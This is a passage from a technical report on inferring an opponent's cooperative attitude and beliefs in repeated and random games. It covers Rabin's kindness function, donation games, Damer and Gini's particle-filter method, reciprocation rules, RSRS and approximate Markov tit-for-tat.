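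| Opponent expected | Equitable payoff | Kindness of L | Kindness of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.5 | (3 − 1.5) / 3 = 0.5 | (0 − 1.5) / 3 = −0.5 |
| U | 5 | (0 − 5) / 5 = −1 | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 |

If the agent plays U and the opponent plays R, the agent gets 5 whatever the opponent expected. But R scores −0.5 if the opponent expected D, because the opponent chose R to gain an extra point, thinking this would leave the agent with nothing. R scores 0 if the opponent expected U, because the opponent was choosing what suited both players. L scores 0.5 if the opponent expected D, even though the agent gets nothing.

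Rabin argues that no change to the payoff table could account for the role of beliefs. In his example of a couple choosing between a boxing match and the opera, the man strictly prefers to join his partner at the boxing match if he thinks she expected him there, but may strictly prefer to stay at the opera if he thinks she went to spoil his evening. A table with one fixed value for each pair of actions can represent only one of these preferences.

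The kindness function sets a standard for judging an action, but it doesn't specify what the opponent expected. Rabin's model avoids this problem because he studies equilibria in which everyone's beliefs match what the others actually do, so the mistaken expectations that concern Damer cannot arise. In an ordinary game, an agent has to estimate the opponent's belief from other evidence before it can apply the function.

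The function also disagrees with attitude in some cases, because it takes little account of how much the opponent must give up to be kind. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent will play D. L would then give the agent 2.1 points on average and R would give it 1.5, so R scores −0.5. But an opponent with an attitude of 1 would choose R, since the expected total is 4.5 with R and 4.1 with L. The function gives this opponent a negative score for not giving up a whole point to bring the agent 0.6. The score can also change sharply when the opponent's belief changes slightly. If the opponent thinks the chance of D is just under 62.5%, R is better for both players on average and scores 0, but just above 62.5% it scores −0.5. Rabin describes the measure as deliberately simple, and notes that smoother versions support the same general results.

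### Four reasons why payoffs mislead

Chance, the agent's own choice, the opponent's mistaken beliefs and shared interests can all separate payoffs from intentions, and they call for different remedies.

Chance is the easiest to deal with. A known rate of action errors makes each observation weaker evidence, but as long as errors are rarer than intended actions, it doesn't reverse what the observation indicates. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, work out how many apparent defections an agent should put down to error in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Write ε for the error rate, and p for the probability that an opponent who intends to cooperate in one round will still intend to in the next. If the agent sees k defections in h rounds, the odds that the opponent meant to cooperate throughout are

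p^h / (1 − p^h) × ((1 − ε) / ε)^(h − 2k).

With ε at 10%, each cooperative move multiplies the odds of cooperative intent by 9 and each defection divides them by 9. Suppose p is 0.85. If the agent looks at a single round and sees a defection, the odds are 5.7 / 9, or about 0.6, so hostile intent is more likely. Over five rounds, the chance that the intention stayed cooperative is only 0.44, which gives prior odds of 0.8. If two of the five moves are defections, the odds rise to about 7 to 1. If three are defections, the odds fall to about 0.09.

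Mahadew and Shock compared an agent that infers intentions in a similar way with one that treats every executed action as intended. Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions had a consistent advantage, which disappeared only when the error rate reached about 25%. When both players inferred intentions, mutual cooperation fell sharply, to about a quarter of rounds, as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, because retaliation for an error gave the other player a real reason to expect hostility.

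An agent can correct for its own choice by asking what it would have received if it had done the same thing and the opponent had acted differently. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes a learning agent that estimates another player's friendliness this way. The agent takes the value to itself of what everyone did and subtracts the average value it would have got across the other player's possible actions. It keeps its own action fixed and weights each of the other player's actions by how likely it thinks that action was, so the other player gets no credit for a payoff the agent would have received anyway.

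The comparison still ignores what the other player knew, and this makes it wrong in the game above. Suppose the agent plays U and thinks L and R equally likely, so that its average payoff is 2.5. The selfish opponent plays R and looks friendly, with a friendliness score of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while the cooperative opponent that expected D plays L and looks hostile, with a score of −2.5.

Mistaken beliefs about the agent's attitude can have the same effect as mistaken beliefs about its action. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) finds that altruism alone does not make two players cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each must also believe, confidently enough to act on it, that the other is altruistic. The problem is greatest when a player loses more by being exploited than it gains by exploiting. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a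 lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. A player with an attitude of one half values its partner's payoff half as much as its own. It cooperates if it expects cooperation, because 3 + 1.5 is more than 4 + 0, and defects if it expects defection, because 2 + 1 is more than 0 + 2. An agent that receives a low payoff from this player may therefore have met someone who cares about it a good deal but expects it to defect.

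A good payoff can also come from shared interest, without anyone having made a mistake. Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, distinguish cooperation, in which players sacrifice something for each other, from coordination, in which their interests already agree. An opponent that plays R expecting U has sacrificed nothing. Any opponent with an attitude above −0.2 would make that choice, so even complete knowledge of the opponent's beliefs would not help the agent learn more from it. The agent has to wait for a situation in which the players' interests diverge.

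### Average games and single games

Damer's simulations give some idea of how often payoffs mislead, because they measure how payoffs vary with attitude across 1,000 random games rather than in a game built to make payoffs misleading. For each pair of attitudes, he finds a Nash equilibrium for players who value outcomes accordingly, and records the actual payoffs it gives them. In games with 16 actions per player, the average payoff is 0.80 when both players have an attitude of 0, 0.87 when both have an attitude of 0.2, and 0.90 when both have an attitude of 1. The opponent's attitude has the largest influence on the agent's payoff, and the agent does better on average with a friendlier opponent.

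This relationship is much less reliable in a single game. Damer and Gini plotted the agent's payoff against both players' attitudes for individual games, four of each size. With 16 actions per player, the plots resemble the average, but each has "pits and outcroppings" where that game's payoffs happen to combine badly or well. With 64 actions, the plots are closer to the average because the players have enough options to find an outcome that suits their attitudes. With two actions, the plots are irregular. Damer notes that in two of the four smallest games, one pair of actions was best for both players whatever their attitudes. The agent's payoff was then the same with a hostile opponent as with a cooperative one, so the likelihood ratio was 1.

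An agent could try to average out such irregularities over many games, but the difference it is looking for is small. If payoffs in single games had a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent would need 16 games just to reduce the standard error of its average payoff to 0.05, half the gap between 0.80 and 0.90.

A more serious problem is that these averages assume each player knows the other's attitude. Damer and Gini also ran the simulation with both players assuming, rightly or wrongly, that the other was indifferent. The agent then no longer gained when the opponent's attitude improved, and it did best when the opponent really was indifferent. This is the strongest evidence for Damer's objection because it shows the effect over 1,000 ordinary random games. An opponent that wants to help but misjudges how the agent will play can leave the agent worse off, on average, than an indifferent opponent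 would.

Knowing each other's attitudes is not enough for players to cooperate either. A random game with 16 actions per player typically has about eight Nash equilibria. Damer and Gini found that when simulated players each picked an equilibrium at random, they often chose actions from different equilibria, and cooperation became impossible.

### When payoffs are good evidence

Payoffs are much better evidence of intent in a donation game, where each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3. An opponent with an attitude of 1 always gives, because the agent gains more than the opponent loses, and a selfish opponent never gives. Neither choice depends on what the opponent expects the agent to do. With the same 10% error rate, the agent receives the 3 points with probability 0.9 from a cooperative opponent and 0.1 from a selfish one. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a single gift raises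 the probability that the opponent is cooperative from 50% to 90%, and the absence of a gift lowers it to 10%. In the earlier game, with the same error rate and prior odds, the highest payoff lowered this probability to 27%.

The donation game has separable payoffs, meaning that the opponent's action has the same effect on the agent whatever the agent does. The agent can account for what it gave up to make its own gift, if it made one, and attribute the rest of its payoff to the opponent. In the earlier game, a switch by the opponent from R to L lowers the agent's payoff by 5 points if the agent is playing U but raises it by 3 points if the agent is playing D. An opponent that misjudges the agent's action can therefore harm the agent while trying to help, which cannot happen when payoffs are separable.

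The success of payoff reading in the Fishery experiment fits this explanation, since the idealised version of that game is a donation game. Damer's Gift Exchange game is of the same sort. The players take turns, and the effect of each player's choice does not depend on what the other does. Damer designed the game to be trivial to analyse, so that the only open question is how the opponent will react. His objection to reading payoffs has little force there.

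The agent does not need full separability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, the opponent's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 3 points if the agent cooperates and by 4 if it defects. Cooperation helps the agent in both cases, so the opponent always knows which of its actions is better for the agent. The opponent's beliefs about what the agent will do can still affect whether it thinks helping is worth the points it gives up, as they do for a player with an attitude of one half, but an attempt to help cannot hurt the agent.

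Help is evidence of a positive attitude only if it cost the helper something. If giving 3 points also earned the giver 1, selfish opponents would give as readily as cooperative ones and the ratio would fall to 1. The size of the cost matters as well, and an agent that only adds up what it has received will miss it. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, constructed partners who each made two choices between money for themselves and money for the participant. The table shows two generous partners, with the amount each gave up in order to provide the participant's gain:

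| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Total cost | Total given | Inferred attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | gives up $29 to provide $29 | avoids losing $15 and provides $96 | $14 | $125 | 1.53 |
| E | gives up $5 to provide $35 | gives up $9 to provide $90 | $14 | $125 | 1.04 |

The last column comes from a Bayesian model that estimates attitude, the weight each partner puts on the participant's payoff. Partner A's first choice makes sense only with a weight of about 1 or more. Its second choice barely affects the estimate, because giving was better for both sides. Partner E's choices require a weight of only about one seventh, and the estimate is as high as 1.04 mainly because the model's prior for acquaintances was already fairly favorable. The participant's payoff and the partner's net loss are the same in both cases, but the partners differ in how much they gave up in a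 single choice relative to how much the participant gained.

Selfish choices differ in the same way. Each of the five selfish partners took a total of $60 and withheld $35, but the inferred attitudes ranged from 0.36 to −0.49. The lowest was for a partner who took $1 for itself when it could have given the participant $35. In two experiments, people's predictions of what the partners would do next closely followed the model, and the totals alone could not explain those predictions.

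To judge what an opponent gave up, the agent has to know what else the opponent could have done. In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues studied a case where this is hidden. A giver receives either $20 or $100 at random and shares some of it, and the recipient sees only the amount shared. A $20 gift might be everything the giver had, but a $25 gift must come from someone who received $100 and kept $75, so a Bayesian observer should think less of the giver who gave more. The 129 participants likewise gave the $25 giver a lower rating for caring about them than the $20 giver. When they could see how much each giver had received, larger gifts always earned higher ratings. Horner and colleagues point out that the reversal depends on there being only two possible sums, and would not appear in every case of hidden wealth.

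The opponent must also know what its action will do, and the agent must know that the opponent knows this. Baumann warns that an agent may mistake cooperation for defection if it doesn't understand how the opponent models their environment. For instance, an opponent that leaves a young fish alone because it wrongly believes the fish will survive the crossing is trying to help, but the agent on the other side of the lake receives nothing.

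When these conditions hold, further rounds add evidence quickly, but identical rounds can show only whether the opponent's attitude exceeds one third. Any opponent above that threshold will give up 1 point to give 3, so the agent can become certain that the threshold is exceeded without learning whether the attitude is 0.4 or 1. A round in which the opponent must give up 2 points to give 3 would separate the two, since an opponent with an attitude of 0.4 would refuse.

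In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study a game in which one player picks between two allocations of money and the other can do nothing, so the chooser need not predict the other's action. Even then, someone might choose the same allocation out of generosity, guilt, indifference or a wish to come out ahead. If the players are dividing a fixed sum, for example, giving the other more also narrows the gap between them, so an observer cannot tell from the choice whether the chooser cares about the other player or dislikes inequality. Stanley and colleagues therefore varied the choices by drawing all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 combinations. In their simulations, an observer who updated its beliefs after each choice came closer and closer to the chooser's true preferences.

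## Estimating attitude and belief from the opponent's actions

Stanley and colleagues used games in which the other player could do nothing, so the chooser's beliefs had no effect on the choice. In most games beliefs do affect choices, so an agent that infers attitude from actions must also estimate the opponent's beliefs. *Achieving Cooperation in a Minimally Constrained Environment* (Damer and Gini, 2008) proposed a way to estimate both, and Damer refined it over the next decade.

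The players face the stream of random games described above, which rules out other standard methods as well as tit-for-tat. Fictitious play predicts an opponent's next action from the frequencies of its past actions, so it needs the same actions to come up again. Learning methods for stochastic games assume that play moves among a limited set of situations, which must recur. Here only the opponent stays the same from game to game, so whatever the agent learns has to be about the opponent.

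### Three unknowns behind one action

Damer and Gini assume that the opponent modifies the payoff table before choosing its action. It adds A times the agent's original payoff to each of its own payoffs, where A is its attitude, and B times its own original payoff to each of the agent's payoffs, where B is its belief about the agent's attitude. It then plays its part in a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. The players still receive the payoffs in the original table.

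A modified game can have several equilibria, so the opponent also needs a rule for choosing one. The opponent's action depends on three things that the agent cannot see: its attitude, its belief about the agent's attitude, and its choice of equilibrium. That belief and the choice of equilibrium determine which action it expects from the agent.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report shows how the three interact:

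| Opponent's attitude | Its belief about the agent's attitude | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | cooperates |
| 0.5 | 0 | cooperates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | depends on the equilibrium: cooperates, defects, or cooperates with probability 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | defects |
| 0 | any | defects |

An opponent with an attitude of 0.5 defects if it thinks the agent is fully cooperative, because it expects the agent to cooperate. If it thinks the agent is indifferent, it expects defection and cooperates. If it thinks the agent's attitude is also 0.5, the modified game has three equilibria, and the opponent acts differently in each.

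If an agent guesses the opponent's belief and estimates only its attitude, any error in the guess will cause an error about intent. Suppose the agent sees a defection and wrongly assumes that the opponent expected a defection in return. It will conclude that the opponent's attitude is below one quarter. But if the opponent expected cooperation, its attitude could be anything up to two thirds. The agent therefore has to estimate all three quantities together.

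### The particle filter

The agent can use a particle filter to estimate the combination of attitude, belief and equilibrium choice behind an observed action. The filter represents the agent's uncertainty by a collection of guesses, called particles, each weighted by its plausibility. No simple formula gives the probability of each combination after the action, but the filter only requires the probability of the action under a given combination, which the agent can find by solving the modified game.

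Suppose a filter has five particles, one from each row of the table, with the mixed equilibrium used for the middle row. Each particle has a weight of 0.2, and the average attitude is 0.5. If the opponent defects, the weights of the two particles that predicted cooperation drop to zero. The middle particle, for which defection had probability 1/3, keeps a third of its weight, and the other two keep all of theirs. After rescaling, the middle particle has a weight of 0.14 and the last two have 0.43 each, and the average attitude falls to 0.29.

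Suppose the next game is the donation game, and the opponent gives. Only an opponent with an attitude above one third would do so, so the particle with an attitude of 0 drops out. Both remaining particles have an attitude of 0.5, which resolves the ambiguity left by the earlier defection. The agent can combine evidence from different games because each particle describes the opponent, not the game.

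The full procedure in Damer's dissertation works as follows:

1. Draw 400 particles. Each has an attitude and a belief taken from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equilibrium rule taken at random from a list. Give each a weight of 1/400.
2. When a new game arrives, build each particle's modified game and solve it for the probability of each of the opponent's 16 actions.
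3. After the opponent acts, multiply each particle's weight by the probability it gave to that action.
4. Calculate the effective number of particles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 400 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight.
5. If this number is below 200, draw a new set of 400 particles, choosing the heavier ones more often. Add random noise to each new particle's attitude and belief, and occasionally replace its equilibrium rule. Keep a new particle only with the probability that it gives to the action just observed.

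The filter needs the noise in the last step to try values it did not draw at the start. Without the noise, fifty copies of one particle would contain no more information than a single particle with fifty times the weight. The noise has a standard deviation about 0.37 times that of the current particles, so it shrinks as they converge.

Damer and Gini's first version used 200 particles and scaled the noise by an estimate of its own error. The agent took that estimate from a table they had prepared by simulating many games, so the method required knowing in advance what kinds of games to expect. The later version removes this requirement.

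Damer and Gini use the starting point of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard procedure that may find different equilibria from different starting points, as the equilibrium rule. The starting point stands in for the many rules that real players might use. Theorists have proposed many ways to select one equilibrium, but have not agreed on any.

Approximating with a particle filter seems to lose little accuracy. Stanley and colleagues compared a particle filter with an exhaustive calculation over a grid of possible preferences, in simulations with up to nine unknowns, and the results always correlated above 0.993. However, their games had no equilibria to solve, and solving for equilibria accounts for much of the computation in Damer's method. *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2010) reports that learning was too slow to be practical with 32 actions per player.

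### How much the agent learns, and from which games

Damer and Gini first tested the filter on opponents whose attitude, belief and equilibrium rule never changed. After 10 to 20 games, the agent earned nearly as much as one given all three from the start. It needed 20 games or more to reach a conclusion about the opponent's intentions, whereas some other learning methods need thousands. In this test the agent predicted the opponent's action and chose the most profitable reply for itself, so its score measures how well it modeled the opponent, not whether the two cooperated.

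The agent's error about the equilibrium rule levelled off near 12%. Some opponents' behaviour contains no information about their rule. If an opponent has an attitude of −1 and believes the agent does too, its modified game is zero-sum, since each player's payoff becomes its original payoff minus the other player's. All the equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so it makes no difference which one the opponent chooses. When attitude and belief are both 1, small changes in either usually leave the opponent's action the same, so the agent can't determine their exact values. Neither failure matters much, because the values the agent can't distinguish lead to the same behaviour.

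An agent can predict an opponent well without knowing its attitude. In games with two actions per player, the agent's predictions were very good but its estimates of attitude and belief were poor. With 32 actions, the reverse was true. A player who chooses among 32 actions rejects 31 alternatives, so the choice reveals a lot about the player's preferences, but it is harder to predict.

Some games reveal nothing about attitude. If the game is zero-sum, the agent's payoff is always the negative of the opponent's, and the opponent's modified payoff is

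own payoff + A × (−own payoff) = (1 − A) × own payoff.

If the players' payoffs always sum to zero, the modified payoff is (1 − A) × own payoff, where A is the player's attitude. Every attitude below 1 then ranks outcomes in the same order, so a hostile opponent and a mostly cooperative one act alike. If the players always receive identical payoffs, the modified payoff is (1 + A) × own payoff, and every attitude above −1 leads to the same behaviour. Damer and Gini also tested games between these extremes. As the players' payoffs became more alike or more opposed, the agent still predicted actions well but estimated attitude and belief less accurately, especially when the payoffs were strongly opposed.

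Separable payoffs have the opposite effect. The opponent does not need to predict the agent, so only the opponent's attitude affects its choice. In these games, Damer and Gini's agent estimated attitude very quickly but could learn nothing about belief or the equilibrium rule. This supports the earlier conclusion that intent is easiest to read in games like the donation game. When the payoffs were only partly separable, the agent could learn attitude, belief and the equilibrium rule.

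Real opponents may change their attitude and belief over time. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini let both drift at random after every game. Even when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the distance from indifferent to fully cooperative, the agent's predictions were about as accurate as picking the right action out of 16 in 55% of games, and its payoffs remained high.

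Sudden changes were more damaging. When the opponent had a fixed probability of drawing entirely new values after each game, the agent learned nothing once that probability exceeded 5%. At 5%, the opponent's values last an average of 20 games, about as long as the agent needs to learn them, compared with only four games at 25%. Against opponents that combined drift with occasional resets, the agent's predictions were often wrong, but it still earned more than an agent that did not learn.

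### Reciprocating an estimated attitude

To cooperate, the agent has to act on its estimate. Damer and Gini's rule is

agent's attitude = estimated attitude of the opponent + 0.1,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. The agent then builds a modified game from its own attitude and its estimate of the opponent's, and plays an equilibrium of it using the rule it thinks the opponent uses.

The extra 0.1 serves the same purpose as the small addition in Baumann's graded tit-for-tat. With perfect estimates after every game, two indifferent agents would reach an attitude of 1 in ten games. In the simulations they took about 30, because each agent had to detect the other's change of attitude before responding. By then they were doing roughly as well as two fully cooperative players.

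Damer and Gini exclude negative attitudes to rule out revenge, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to harm the opponent. They also exclude attitudes above 1, because two agents with such attitudes would each try to make the other accept the larger share, and both could end up worse off.

The size of the addition matters less than this reasoning suggests. Damer and Gini found that two agents cooperated with any addition of zero or more. A likely reason is that, with the lower limit, an agent that underestimates an indifferent opponent's attitude still adopts 0, while one that overestimates it becomes friendlier. Agents also don't need very friendly attitudes. In the average payoffs given earlier, an attitude of 0.2 on both sides brought most of the gain that an attitude of 1 did.

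The addition can also benefit the agent, which on average earned more with an attitude of 0.1 than with 0 when its opponent had a positive attitude. Damer explains that the opponent can then aim for an outcome good for both, confident that the agent will not switch to one that is slightly better for itself and much worse for the opponent. This benefit requires the opponent to know the agent's attitude.

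The rule limits exploitation but doesn't prevent it. An opponent that remains indifferent keeps the agent's attitude at about 0.1, and does slightly better than it would against an agent that was also indifferent. The agent maintains this attitude however much evidence of the opponent's indifference it collects. Damer and Gini suggest that a better rule would consider how certain the agent is about the opponent, and how certain the opponent seems to be about the agent.

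Estimating the opponent's attitude does not give an agent a motive to cooperate, so the reciprocation rule has to provide one. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the estimate from the motive in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent placed a fixed weight λ on the other's payoff and 1 − λ on its own, which corresponds to an attitude of λ / (1 − λ). Some agents also used a particle filter to estimate the opponent's λ, its general tendency to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocated and how consistently it chose. Adding the filter made almost no difference to cooperation when λ was 0, and helped modestly when λ was already near the level at which agents began to cooperate. When one agent cared much more than the other, it was regularly exploited because it could not lower its λ in response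 to what it learned.

### Updating on attitude alone

Baumann describes a simpler method that leaves out belief and equilibrium choice. The agent starts with a probability for each attitude from 0 to 1 and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the opponent acts.

In the game of random costs used earlier, an opponent with attitude A helps if the cost to itself is below 3A. Suppose that the agent can see the cost, that all attitudes are equally likely at first, and that the opponent makes an action error 10% of the time. If the opponent helps at a cost of 1.5 and refuses at a cost of 2.4, the probability that its attitude is between 0.5 and 0.8 rises from 30% to 79%. Baumann's payoff-based estimator would need many rounds to be as precise, because it doesn't use the cost of each act of help.

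The calculation is easy here because the payoffs are separable. In general, Baumann considers the probability of an action given an attitude very difficult to estimate. As a shortcut for symmetric games in which the agent observes everything, he suggests that the agent estimate how likely it would be to take the same action if it had that attitude. This assumes that the opponent has the same understanding of the game and the same expectations as the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that expects cooperation would never defect with an attitude of 0.8 but might with 0.5. It would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about an opponent that defected because it expected defection. Baumann did not test the method.

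Another simplification is to predict the opponent's actions without modelling what it wants. The player in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, in each of two states of a shared resource. These four probabilities are enough to choose a reply in that game. However, the player cannot tell from them whether the opponent cares about it or only fears retaliation, and cannot use them in a new game where actions are not labelled as cooperation or defection.

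### Opponents that do not fit the model

Damer and Gini's method depends on knowing the opponent's payoffs, because in a game that nobody has played before, they are the agent's only basis for predicting what the opponent will do. Damer suggests that where the agent can see what goods each player receives but not how much the opponent values them, the particles could represent different valuations instead of attitudes. The agent would then have more to learn from each action.

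The method also depends on the opponent playing an equilibrium. Equilibrium play often gives many actions zero probability, and the published procedure does not allow for action errors. One error can therefore eliminate a particle that had the opponent's attitude, belief and equilibrium rule right. The noise added during resampling may later bring a similar particle back, but the agent loses good evidence in the meantime. A simple remedy is to assume a small chance that the opponent picks an action uniformly at random. If that chance were 5%, each of the 16 actions would have a probability of at least 0.3%, so a single error could no longer rule out a correct particle.

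Damer acknowledges that the filter cannot learn any strategy it does not cover. The experiments hardly tested this, since the fixed opponents chose their actions in the way the filter assumed, with attitudes and beliefs drawn from the same distribution as the initial particles. The results show that the agent can recover the three quantities when they exist, but not how the method performs against people or programs that choose in some other way.

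A single number may also be too little to describe what an opponent wants. Suppose an opponent dislikes being ahead, and subtracts 0.6 points from the value of an outcome for every point of its lead. Offered either 4 for itself and 1 for the agent or 3 each, it takes the equal split. It gives up 1 point to provide the agent with 2, which implies an attitude of at least one half. Offered either 3 for itself and 4 for the agent or 2 for itself and 7 for the agent, it takes the first. It refuses to give up 1 point to provide the agent with 3, which implies an attitude of at most one third. No single attitude fits both choices. Stanley and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, that a model with a term for inequality but none for altruism will record concern for others as dislike of inequality.

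*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. It estimates how much a language model values its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It also estimates how often the model looks only one round ahead, how much it discounts the future, how consistently it picks the better action, how much it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random. A low contribution to a shared fund might come from selfishness or from poor planning, and estimating preferences and decision-making together allows for either explanation.

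Abels and colleagues avoided having to estimate beliefs by telling each model what rule its partner would follow. Three language models played a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about managing a common resource, with 500 scenarios of each game. To check their estimates, the researchers instructed the models to give a particular share of the weight they placed on money to the partner's payoff. The average estimate of this share was 0.05 when the instructions set it to 0, and 0.93 when they set it to 1. The method can therefore at least tell very selfish players from very generous ones.

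Without such instructions, the weight that the language models gave their partner changed with the situation, which is a problem for any method that carries an estimate from one situation to another. In simple choices between allocations, all three language models weighted themselves and the partner about equally, which corresponds to an attitude of about 1. In all three games, they gave the partner a weight close to zero. Models fitted to the allocation choices consistently underpredicted the language models' own payoffs in the final round of the games, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. Damer and Gini's agent relies on attitude staying the same from game to game. This evidence suggests that attitude may stay the same among similar games but not between strategic games and simple allocation choices.

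### Acting on a prediction that may be wrong

The reciprocating agent's particle filter predicts the opponent's next action, but the agent ignores that prediction and responds only to the estimated attitude, which Damer calls counterintuitive. Choosing the most profitable reply to the prediction would be risky, because an opponent that expected this reply could exploit it. Damer's alternative is Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS). In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before replying.

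RSRS has two settings. The prediction weight, w, is the probability that the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the agent assumes that the opponent will choose its own best reply to the agent's strategy. The risk factor, r, limits how much the agent can lose in the worst case. The agent chooses the strategy that maximises

w × payoff against the prediction + (1 − w) × payoff against a best-replying opponent,

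provided that no action by the opponent can reduce its expected payoff to more than r below the amount it could guarantee itself.

Damer illustrates this with a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. The agent predicts that its opponent will play Rock, and r is high enough not to matter. Always playing Spock, which beats Rock, earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and −0.5 against a best-replying opponent. Playing Spock 60% of the time and Scissors 40% earns 0.7 in both cases. Always playing Spock has an expected payoff of 1.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = 2w − 0.5, which exceeds 0.7 only when w is above 0.6, so RSRS switches from the mixture to Spock at that point. If r is 0, the agent plays all five actions equally often whatever w is, which guarantees it an average payoff of 0.

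In Damer's tests, the agent adjusted both settings as it played. It raised r when it had earned more than the guaranteed amount and lowered it when it had earned less. It set w by comparing how well the prediction and the best-reply assumption explained the opponent's past actions. Within 10 to 20 rounds, the agent learned to exploit an opponent that always chose its best reply. It reacted slowly to an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then exploited what it had seen, because good early results had led the agent to rely more on its prediction and take more risk. These tests repeated the same game for 100 rounds and used fictitious play for the prediction, so they do not show how RSRS would work with the particle filter in a stream of new games.

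RSRS cannot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent predicts that the opponent will cooperate with probability q, it expects to earn 1 + 4q by defecting and 3q by cooperating. A best-replying opponent defects whatever the agent does, so against that opponent the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. With weight w on the prediction and 1 − w on the best reply, defecting earns 1 + wq more than cooperating, which is positive for every prediction and weight.

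Damer attributes this to a general rule that RSRS never selects a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. That is too broad, as the following game shows:

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent plays Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up earns the agent 1 point more than Down against either L or R. But an opponent that sees the agent commit to Up will play L, leaving the agent with 2. If the agent commits to playing Down slightly more than half the time, the opponent does better with R and the agent earns almost 3.5. With a prediction weight of 0 and a risk factor of 1, RSRS would choose such a mixture even though Up dominates it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no commitment within a single round can change the opponent's best reply. The reward for cooperating comes in later rounds, which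 RSRS does not count.

Damer planned to combine the two methods, so that the agent would respond to its prediction while valuing the opponent's payoff according to its chosen attitude. With an attitude of 1, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 5 and 2, so RSRS would choose to cooperate. If the safety limit still applied to the agent's real payoffs, the agent would need a risk factor of at least 1, since cooperating can yield 0, while defecting guarantees at least 1.

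## Judging an action by its expected consequences

An agent that can see its opponent's actions may not need a full model of the opponent's attitude and beliefs. It can judge each action by its expected consequences and ignore what happens afterwards. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* illustrates the difference with a game in which one player divides some money by rolling one of two dice. Suppose the fair die gives an even split 90% of the time and a very unequal one 10% of the time, and the unfair die does the reverse. A cooperative opponent picks the fair die and a selfish one picks the unfair die. If the agent sees only the split, and it is very unequal, the agent's odds that the opponent is cooperative fall to a ninth of what they were. If the agent also saw the opponent pick the fair die, the unequal split should not count against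 the opponent.

Bayes' rule supports this view. Given the opponent's attitude, the probability of an action and its result is the probability of the action multiplied by the probability of the result given that action. The second factor is the same for every attitude, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Once the agent knows the action and its likely effects, the result adds no information about intent.

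### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, applied this principle shortly before they developed consequentialist conditional cooperation. Their strategy, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses the same kind of cooperative and selfish policies, learned through self-play. The agent starts by cooperating and compares each of the opponent's actions with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen. The difference is the opponent's debit for that turn:

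debit = opponent's expected total reward after its actual action − opponent's expected total reward after the cooperative action.

Both expectations assume that the players cooperate from the next turn on, so the debit is what the opponent gains from a single deviation. The agent adds up the debits, and when the total passes a threshold it follows the selfish policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the opponent loses more than α times the total from the lack of cooperation, where α is greater than 1. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the opponent did during those turns.

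In the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with mutual cooperation, the opponent gains 5 − 3 = 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each round of mutual defection. With a threshold of zero and α at 1.5, the punishment must take away more than 3 points, so it lasts two rounds. The opponent earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over the three rounds, instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating. A constant defector can repeat this cycle forever, leaving the agent with 2 points every three rounds, 1 fewer than it would get by always defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing α after each punishment to limit such losses.

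They prove that if the agent's calculations are exact and there is no noise, even a fully informed opponent does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. The main condition is that the opponent's loss if cooperation ended forever must exceed its largest gain from one deviation divided by δ, the weight it gives to a reward one turn later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means 2 / (1 − δ) > 2 / δ, which holds if δ is above one half. The opponent can't gain by cheating slowly either, because the punishment grows with the accumulated gains. Under consequentialist conditional cooperation, by contrast, an opponent could gain by defecting in 19% of rounds indefinitely.

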